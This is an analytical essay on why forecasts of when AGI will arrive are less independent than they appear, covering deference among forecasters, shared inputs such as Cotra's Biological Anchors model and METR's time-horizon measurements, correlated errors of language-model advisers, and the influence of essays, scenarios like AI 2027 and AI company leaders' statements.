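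His readers' inside views weren't free of influence either, because they had just read an argument for a high number by someone many of them respected. Some may have reported his view as their inside view, then returned to their own when asked for an overall answer. If so, the poll partly measured how persuasive the post was.

Kokotajlo recalled the poll in a discussion that began when another user objected to his calling 20 years or more a "long" timeline. The user worried that readers might think experts agreed on earlier dates, and that an information cascade toward those dates might follow. Kokotajlo replied that cascades were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were, and that early dates carried more stigma. Neither persuaded the other about cascades, but they agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

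Both of them could have been right, because deference moves a person's expected date for AGI toward the dates given by people they trust, which may be later or earlier than their own. It can even have both effects on the same person. A more recent forum commenter, who gave even odds to the full automation of AI research within five years, wrote that deferring to others made their median somewhat later but also raised their probability for very short timelines, presumably because some of the people they listened to expected AI even sooner. Deference therefore widened their distribution, whereas herding is usually expected to narrow opinion.

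Nobody appears to have repeated Clarke's survey since 2022, so the main data on whom people defer to predate ChatGPT. Deference probably moves people's timelines in a different direction now. A newcomer who adopted Cotra's date in 2022 would have said 2040 or later, while one who deferred to Kokotajlo or the head of a leading AI company in 2025 would have given a much earlier date. Clarke's results are therefore best read as describing the forums just before most of the shift in timelines. They also provide little information about machine-learning researchers and superforecasters, whose forecasts moved as well.

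### What people think their peers believe

People who defer to their colleagues can only follow what they think those colleagues believe. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tested how well experts know their colleagues' views. In February and March 2025 they asked 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Each person estimated the chance that someone will create one by 2040, then predicted the median estimate of the others in their field. Their pay depended partly on how accurate the prediction was.

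| Field | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

Only the philosophers and other academics, and the four people without specific expertise, came close to predicting their own group's median, and even they may have been lucky. Four of the five groups predicted between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. If people had known their colleagues' views well, their predictions should have varied as much as the medians did. Instead, almost everyone seems to have guessed about a third, which happened to be close to the median in two groups.

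The AI experts' error is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that these experts may have believed they had special insight, or that their colleagues were too cautious. Social pressure may also have kept people from stating early dates, making such predictions seem rarer than they were. The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for this. In that case, the AI experts could have been right about their field and wrong only about who took the survey.

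If the experts really did misjudge their colleagues' views, deference would lead them all to give an estimate that none of them would have reached alone. Suppose every AI expert has an independent impression of 50% but thinks that colleagues say 32%. If each moves halfway towards that figure, they will all say 41%. If they later learned each other's original impressions, they could all return to 50% at once. An outsider would probably look for news about AI to explain the rise, even though there had been none.

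Some participants also mentioned other experts' AI timelines among the reasons for their estimates, and one cited the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Another described deferring to a published paper for a lower bound on the chance of digital minds by 2030, and used its figure of 0.1%. Caviola and Saad point out that the paper used 0.1% to be generous to sceptics and says the real chance is much higher. The participant seems to have given the paper's lower bound as a best guess. Deference makes this error easy because people remember a number more easily than the reason it was chosen.

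Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, also misjudge each other's views. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The researchers generally didn't regard alignment work and making AI more capable as mutually exclusive, but they predicted that their community would. They also overestimated how much their community values intelligence compared with skills such as collaboration, as did the effective altruists in a parallel survey.

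These questions were not about timelines, and researchers may know their colleagues' timelines better, because people state them so often. But the date someone gives in conversation is usually an all-things-considered view, which already takes other people's opinions into account, or a cautious version of one. A researcher could therefore know every colleague's stated date without knowing what any of them would have said independently.

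## Models, data and AI advice that many forecasts share

Forecasters who have never deferred to each other can still make the same errors if they rely on the same model or data. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion about Open Philanthropy, one commenter's rough view was that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but that if forced to give an opinion, they would be most influenced by "the bio anchors lineage of work and the METR time horizon work". Many of the best-known forecasts since 2020 draw on one or both.

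### How Cotra's model arrived at 2052

Cotra's Biological Anchors model estimates when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train a human-level AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten explained the model step by step in its 2022 post *Biological Anchors*. Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. She raised this to 10^16 for an AI, reasoning that engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

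Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Cotra made six estimates, called "anchors", of the computation needed to train one of this size. She based three on trends in earlier neural networks, which gave 10^30 operations if the AI could learn from tasks lasting minutes, 10^33 if the tasks had to last hours, and 10^36 if they had to last years. She based the other three on comparisons with a human childhood (10^24 operations), the whole of evolution (10^41) and the information in the human genome (10^33).

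Cotra then estimated the cost. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

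The forecast is the first year in which the budget covers the cost. If better algorithms halve the anchor of 10^33 operations every 2.5 years, the cost would have fallen to $625 trillion by 2025. That is still 625,000 times the budget, a gap of just over 19 doublings. Cheaper computation, better algorithms and bigger budgets together narrow that gap by 1.3 doublings a year, so somebody could afford human-level AI in about 2040. The full model has a later median, 2052, because some anchors require much more computation and budgets can't keep doubling forever. Its probability was 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

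Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they measure the task in very different ways. Exponential growth explains much of this agreement. In the worked example, making the task a thousand times harder delays human-level AI by less than eight years, as long as budgets keep growing. The anchors also share assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending, so a mistake in any of these moves all six dates in the same direction.

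### What later versions changed

Cotra did make such a mistake about algorithms. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who compared six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same performance, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score. She wrote that she had done very little research on the subject.

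According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this test. At the frontier of AI, algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year. Cotra had assumed growth of about 30% a year, a judgement based mainly on one paper about image recognition. Changing only this rate in the worked example brings the date forward from 2040 to 2030.

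Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Davidson had his own reason for an earlier date, so his report added something to Cotra's. But both reports used similarly low estimates of algorithmic progress, which is partly why both dates now look late. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got 2030.

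The commenter in the forum discussion instead thought Cotra's date was too late mainly because her model left out AI's contribution to its own development. The successive medians suggest that both this omission and the growth rates mattered, since adding AI's contribution moved the date by about ten years and correcting the growth rates moved it by another thirteen. But according to the Astral Codex Ten post, AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026, so the omission can't explain why progress before then was faster than Cotra expected.

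Other people changed the inputs to Cotra's model. Kokotajlo has recalled setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. The 2022 blog post used different weights for the anchors, smaller budgets, slower economic growth, a slower fall in prices and faster progress in algorithms. These changes partly cancelled out, and the median moved to about 2065.

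| Version | Main change | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | None | 2052 |
| Kokotajlo | His own estimate of each parameter | About 2030 |
| *Biological Anchors*, 2022 | New weights, budgets and growth rates | About 2065 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | Epoch AI's figures in Davidson's model | 2030 |

The medians are up to 35 years apart, so sharing a framework doesn't force people to agree. One critic told Kokotajlo that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters must start with an intuition and choose parameters to match it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Either account could be true of a given user. If the critic is right about most users, Cotra's framework caused little of their agreement, because they would have reached the same dates without it.

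Whatever parameters they choose, users of the framework all assume that human-level AI will arrive once "effective compute", meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, passes some threshold. If AGI depends on an idea that more computation doesn't help anyone find, Kokotajlo's 2030 and Cotra's 2052 are both too early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also pointed out that the model used single values for important quantities, such as how fast prices fall, where it should have used a range. Anyone who adopted its distribution in 2020 therefore probably adopted error bars that were too narrow.

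*AI 2027* also belongs to this family. The scenario predicts how much computing power the leading companies will have, and its team's later model, the AI Futures Model, projects effective compute. But the team used METR's measurements of what AI can do, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace human programmers.

### METR's time horizons as a common input

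To measure AI progress, METR compares AI systems with people on software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines a version of this test with 228 tasks. METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks, typically about four times per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. For each system, METR fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and used the curve to find the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

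That length is the system's *time horizon*. GPT-4's was about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure refers to how long human experts take, not how long an AI can work unattended. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024.

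A line that straight invites people to extend it, and many forecasters did:

- The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could take over coding.
- The AI Futures Model of December 2025 used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for fully automated coding.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, projected horizons under slower growth in computing power.
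- Sarma and colleagues suggested that AI could do week-long projects by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued.
- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a January forecast that she had based on the trend.
- *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extended the trend to tasks that take people a working week, month or year. It presents the dates as what would happen if the trend continued, and not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

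Some of the people who use the measurements also help to produce them. Cotra now works at METR, as does Joel Becker, one of the three who studied compute slowdowns. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and contributed to METR's latest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It makes sense for METR to hire people who think hard about timelines, but when its staff and an outside forecaster agree, both may be relying on the same measurements.

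As with Cotra's model, people can use the same data and still disagree. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a system's horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a pace set by the computing power available for experiments. Horizons and computing power both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so in their model halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. This moves the model's date for AI doing month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and its date for 80% reliability back by seven years.

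The AI Futures team adjusts the trend in the opposite direction, because it expects AI to speed up research and so make horizons grow faster. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that researchers run short of computation before they run short of labour. The two groups therefore disagree about what limits AI research, and METR's past measurements can't settle the disagreement.

### What error these forecasts would share

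The same data can mislead many forecasters at once. In January 2026, the best AI system had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress was speeding up. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer system, and Cotra thought her forecast already looked much too conservative. Anyone else who relied on the same trend would have been too cautious for the same reason.

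The measurements have also become less precise as AI has improved, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. The estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for that model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

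Another weakness is the data on how long the tasks take people. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. METR (2026) calculated in March that allowing for noise in the human times might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

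These errors affect forecast dates less than you might expect. If every horizon is 2.3 times too high but the growth rate is right, models will reach any given horizon only 1.2 doublings later than forecast. The table shows this delay for the original doubling time of seven months and for the four months reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

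| Possible problem | True horizons compared with METR's | Delay if they double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in human times | 30% lower | 2 months | 4 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times lower | 5 months | 8 months |
| AGI depends on skills like visual computer use | 40 to 100 times lower | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |

The last row comes from METR (2026), which reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when AI had to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the systems' vision was poor. The delay in that row is based on those horizons growing as fast as the ones for software, and it could be much longer if they grow more slowly. The choice of software tasks could therefore make all these forecasts wrong by years, whereas the errors that critics allege in METR's statistics would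 mostly change them by months.

Progress in judgement may be harder to extrapolate than progress in vision. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, progress remained exponential in some areas, but AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters who extrapolate from time horizons on software tasks to fully automated research assume that AI systems' judgement will catch up, or that AI research needs less judgement than it seems to.

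The doubling time might be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which would make recent systems look less capable than they are and the trend look slower. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so doublings at different points on the trend don't all represent the same amount of progress.

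Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's reading of the data, even though a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart accounts for 98% of the variation. Results published since then count against a slowdown so far. A close fit to past data can't show how long a trend will last, though, and if growth slows, everyone who extends this trend will have forecast dates that are too early.

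The AI Futures team has tried to rely less on time horizons. In 2026 it said it was unclear what horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods independently gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident.

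That agreement deserves some weight, since revenue and coding speed could easily have given other dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for each method, and all three methods use the same model. To estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, Kokotajlo drew partly on another METR study, and he deferred partly to Lifland and another researcher on how fast the effect is growing. Apart from Lifland, who had seen the results of a simpler version, the team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

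### What RAND counts as independent

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues trust the shift towards earlier dates more because three methods, which they call independent, all show it. But they also report that compute-based forecasting has few independent models or modellers, that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. They still give the shift their highest rating for robustness, which they say reflects how consistent and independent a signal is.

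Some of the review's examples of independent evidence are less independent than they sound. It cites an "independent European policy assessment" which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as a review of the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues also say growth in computing power and growth in time horizons are independent trends that can corroborate each other. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, computing power drives time horizons, so the two trends would tend to rise and slow down together.

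The review also reports that compute-based models give dates around 2030 with updated inputs. It cites a 2025 blog post by "John C", apparently the same recalculation by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten discusses. Someone who saw the date in both the policy report and the popular blog might well think that two groups had calculated it independently.

There is a reasonable case for the review's position, because surveys and compute models have different weaknesses. The wording of a survey question doesn't affect chip prices, and researchers who have never seen a compute model can't be influenced by its error about algorithmic progress. When the researchers' dates and the models' dates both move earlier, this is better evidence than two compute models moving together. Still, giving three methods three times the weight of one would be a mistake.

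Agreement across methods has also misled people. The 2022 blog post noted that Cotra and a Metaculus forecast both had a median of 2052, and that AI experts in the 2016 survey had given a date only ten years later. The post suggested that an optimist might take this as a sign that good methods all lead to the truth. Most forecasters now consider those dates too late. Metaculus users could have read Cotra's report, but the survey came before it, so she and the experts probably underestimated AI progress separately. Forecasters who share no source can still make the same mistake if progress surprises all of them.

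The RAND review relies on agreement about the direction of change, which is a weaker and therefore safer claim than agreement about a date. Even so, forecasters who were all too cautious in 2020 would all move their dates earlier as they learned of the same progress. This shared movement would show that they had been too cautious without showing that their new dates were right.

### Language models as a common adviser

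Forecasters increasingly share another source, language models. If many people consult the same few models, each may think they have a second opinion when they have all received the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how much models' forecasts differ by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known.

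The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters removes two-thirds of the squared error if their errors are unrelated, but only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77.

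Some of the models might have seen the answers during training, so Spiro removed the questions on which all three had been extremely confident and right. The correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. It probably arises because companies train their models on much of the same text, use human feedback in similar ways and build similar networks.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' opinions are. Spiro measured each error as the probability a model gave minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has expressed an opinion. Some of the correlation also comes from surprising outcomes that anyone would have got wrong. The comparison with people is loose too, because their range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other research on different questions.

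All three models also overestimated the probability of yes answers, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the same bias applies to a question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2035?", people who ask a model will hear dates that are too early. This is only a guess, since few questions about AGI have known answers. A model's training text also includes the well-known timelines, so someone who asks it when AGI will come may get a blend of Cotra, Metaculus and *AI 2027* without learning how much each contributed.

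Spiro then looked for signs that language models had influenced people. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 179 of the Metaculus questions were open both before and after. Between the start of that month and the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as they should when news arrives. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only 0.2 points closer to the models for every 10 points that separated them, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.36).

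This doesn't show that language models had no influence. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that reliable detection would need about 500 questions. The comparison also used models that didn't exist in February 2023, when few forecasters had been using any language model for long. Metaculus users are also a poor group to test for deference to these models. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three, so they had less reason to accept a model's answer than a student or a busy official would.

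Spiro's last test suggests that influence may have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts and the models' forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation disappeared. The models may have learned people's biases from their training text, but the evidence is weak because the test compared only five subject areas.

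### When people know that others ask the same AI

Sensible people would give less weight to agreement if they knew it came from one AI. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds AI advice to the standard cascade model, in which people take turns choosing between two answers. Some people have their own independent evidence, and the rest all see the same answer from an AI. Nobody can tell who used the AI, but everyone knows what share of people use it and how accurate it is.

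Sharing an AI then has two opposing effects. Long runs of agreement become more likely, because many people are repeating one answer. But each run also becomes less convincing, because later people know it may be an echo. Wang finds that the result depends on how accurate the AI is:

- If the AI is less accurate than a person's own evidence, and more than half of people use it, the group is more likely to settle on the wrong answer than it would be without AI. Discounting the echo isn't enough to make up for it. When few people use the AI, the group can do slightly better than without it, if people toss a coin to break ties.
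- If the AI is much more accurate than a person's own evidence, someone who uses it will eventually contradict a mistaken run, and the others will realise what the AI's answer was. They then follow it, so the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. Independent evidence no longer improves the outcome at all.
- In between, a better AI can make the group worse.

A more accurate AI can make the group less accurate. Suppose people's own evidence is right 70% of the time and one person in ten uses the AI. If the AI is right slightly less than 84.5% of the time, people whose own evidence contradicts the AI's answer still act on that evidence, so the group can correct some of the AI's mistakes and ends up wrong about 12% of the time. Above 84.5%, the AI's answer outweighs a person's own contrary evidence and one earlier contrary answer combined. Everyone follows it from then on, and the group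 is wrong about 15.5% of the time. The AI has to be right about 88% of the time for the group to be as accurate as it was just below the threshold.

The people in Wang's model reason perfectly and know how many others use AI. Real readers of forecasts don't know which forecasters consulted an AI or how much its answer affected them, so they probably discount the forecasts too little. But real forecasters can publish probabilities and say what they asked an AI, while the people in Wang's model can give only one of two answers.

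The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is unusually open about its use of language models, which wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines. The researchers used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at first, and later Claude Opus 4.5. They made the substantive decisions, checked the references and corrected the drafts, which sometimes cited papers that don't exist, confused distinct concepts or overstated how confident a source was. They report seeing no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, but they watched for blind spots that the models might share.

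At least one confusion survived in the review. Its summary correctly describes the standard in the large survey of AI researchers as machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter describes it as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard. A human author could have made the same mistake, so it doesn't show that a language model was responsible. But if other institutions use the same models to summarise research on timelines, their reports may share mistakes and emphases, and policymakers may take them for independent assessments.

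Developers have since replaced the three models that Spiro tested, and no comparable study of their successors seems to have appeared. Newer models may make fewer errors, but their remaining errors could be just as similar across models, especially if the models search the web and find the same pages. Researchers could ask current models for the probability of AGI by several fixed dates, with and without web access, and compare the answers with the best-known published forecasts. To measure the effect on people, they could let a random half of a group of forecasters consult a model before answering. If the model influences them, their forecasts should be closer to its answer, and probably to each other, than those of the other half.

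## Case histories of essays, scenarios and lab leaders' statements

Far more people have read essays about AI timelines than have opened Cotra's spreadsheet. If famous texts and speakers persuade mainly by authority, we would expect readers to change their predicted dates when the authors do, and to cite the authors as their reason. If readers are responding to AI progress, we would expect them to often change their dates at other times, and some to keep their dates when the authors change theirs.

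### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computation used in training runs was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar factor, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student, and attributed the improvement to such growth. He expected a jump of the same size in the four years after GPT-4 to produce systems that could do an AI researcher's job.

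The essays reached readers well beyond AI safety. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner for over four hours when they came out, and Ivanka Trump recommended them to her followers that September. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essays, which managed more than $1.5 billion a year later. Its backers need not have believed in AGI by 2027, since they could profit from demand for chips without it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the series one of the most extraordinary documents he had read. Such praise doesn't show whether readers changed their timelines, and nobody appears to have asked them for their timelines before and after reading.

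In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In December it announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. Suppose Ann read Aschenbrenner's essays in June and moved her median from 2040 to 2032. She could truthfully say that he changed her mind, but if she would have moved to 2032 anyway after seeing o3, the essays only brought the change forward by six months. Neither Ann nor a historian who interviews her can tell, because they can't observe what she would have believed without reading the essays. Someone else might also have made the same case, perhaps on Patel's podcast, if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

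The *AI 2027* team's revisions give a better test of influence, because not all of them followed new AI results.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, readers could judge its arguments, but they also had reasons to trust its authors. Astral Codex Ten introduced Kokotajlo as the author of a 2021 post that had predicted the next four years of AI reasonably well, and Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in a RAND forecasting programme. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read the scenario. In June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of its forecasting model and complained of having seen people base life decisions on it. OpenAI released o3 to the public two weeks after the scenario appeared, so here too readers encountered the text and new AI results at about the same time.

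The team has since published four revisions. The likes are for each post on the team's blog. The counts for the first three come from a list by the AI Futures Project, and the count for the last comes from the post itself.

| Revision | Direction | Main reason given | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Later | A rebuilt forecasting model | 188 |
| April 2026 | More than a year earlier | New models' results, mainly on METR's tests | 165 |
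| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new ways of estimating the date | 117 |
| November 2026 | A year or more earlier | METR's assessment of Anthropic | 209 |

The press treated the first revision as news about the authors. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". In January the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and other articles contained substantial errors, and asked readers not to assume that they represented the team's views. A reader who took the 2027 in *AI 2027* to be the team's old median would have overestimated the delay, and could have pushed back their own forecast by more than the team had.

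Some people had already lengthened their timelines for their own reasons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. Horizons were instead doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days of 2024 but far short of the jump he had considered possible. He published this four months before the team's revision, with data that anyone could check. The Guardian's article also quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, who said that many others had moved to later dates as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were.

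These examples are evidence against the idea that the field waited for Kokotajlo's lead. Greenblatt may even have influenced the team, since he later wrote another scenario with them and they rely on his judgement for some of their inputs. But the examples cover only two people, both specialists, and the readers most likely to have copied the team never publish forecasts.

Critics also objected to the title of AI 2027, saying that a year on the cover fed the hype about AI despite any caveats in the footnotes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, treated the scenario as fiction and argued that making AGI look imminent helps the companies the scenario warns about. The authors replied that they had written a scenario, that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI when they began, and that a concrete story can be checked.

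In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, but they considered that a worse indicator and led with the lower figure. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. People who only wanted to excite readers would probably not have led with the lower figure. Still, the critics have a point about the title, because far more people will see "2027" than will read the grading.

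### Why early dates travel further

Suppose twenty forecasters give median dates for AGI that average 2045, with a standard deviation of eight years. The earliest median will typically be about 2030. If journalists interview only the forecaster who gave it, their readers will think forecasters expect AGI fifteen years sooner than they do, even though nobody has exaggerated. Journalists have an ordinary reason to choose that forecaster, since nearer dates are usually more newsworthy.

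People who write about AI timelines are also self-selected. Someone who thinks the world has three years left to prepare has a stronger reason to write 165 pages about it than someone who expects AGI in 2070. People who expect AGI later are therefore harder to find, and a newcomer who reads everything available will still get a slanted sample.

The likes in the table offer only weak support for this. The post with later dates got more likes than the April post with earlier dates, and the November post, with the most alarming dates, got the most. The January post that corrected the press got 65. The blog's audience changed over the year and older posts had longer to collect likes, so small differences mean little. Subscribers to a forecasting blog also aren't typical readers. The Guardian did report a postponement, but only because the original date was already famous. A forecaster who moved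 from 2040 to 2043 would not have made the news.

### Dates from the heads of AI companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, or roughly the early 2030s. A year later he announced that OpenAI aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and by March 2025 his company was telling the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. He has said that he and his co-founders planned for a twenty-year project when they started the company in 2010, so his date has barely moved.

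Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he said it would be smarter than the smartest human by about the end of 2025. Neither prediction came true on time, and he does not seem to have lost his audience as a result.

Some influential people have said openly that insiders changed their views on AI timelines. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the New York Times told his listeners that person after person from the AI companies and the government had been telling him that AGI was about to arrive. His colleague Kevin Roose cited insiders' alarm as a reason he believed it was near. Both are clear cases of deference, since neither man could inspect what the insiders had seen. Both statements also came within months of o3 and of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model that had briefly shaken the stock market, and Roose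 also cited the improvement in AI systems.

One reason to distrust company leaders' AGI forecasts is that early dates help them raise money. To investors who want a 15% annual return, a payoff due in three years is worth 2.7 times as much today as the same payoff due in ten. A leader who needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres therefore has a reason to predict AGI in three years. Early dates also help with recruitment, because ambitious researchers want to work where AGI will be built, and a leader who predicts 2035 while a rival predicts 2027 seems to admit to being behind.

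The usual reply is that these leaders see models that the public doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example. From Anthropic's released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Seeing unreleased models gives leaders a real advantage over outsiders in forecasting the next year, but hardly any in forecasting 2035. Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic comes from forecasts over eighteen months, where the advantage should be greatest.

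The incentives don't always favour exaggeration either. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement made progress sound slower than the private one did. Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down that September, which would not obviously help the company raise money, although rules that slow everyone can protect the companies already in front.

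In early November Anthropic was warning prospective investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A company selling shares wants to sound promising, but investors can sue it for misleading them, so a date in a filing deserves more trust than the same date in an interview.

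### An assessment that outsiders cannot check

An outside evaluator with access to a company's data could, in principle, mean that others no longer have to guess at its leaders' motives. METR tried this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

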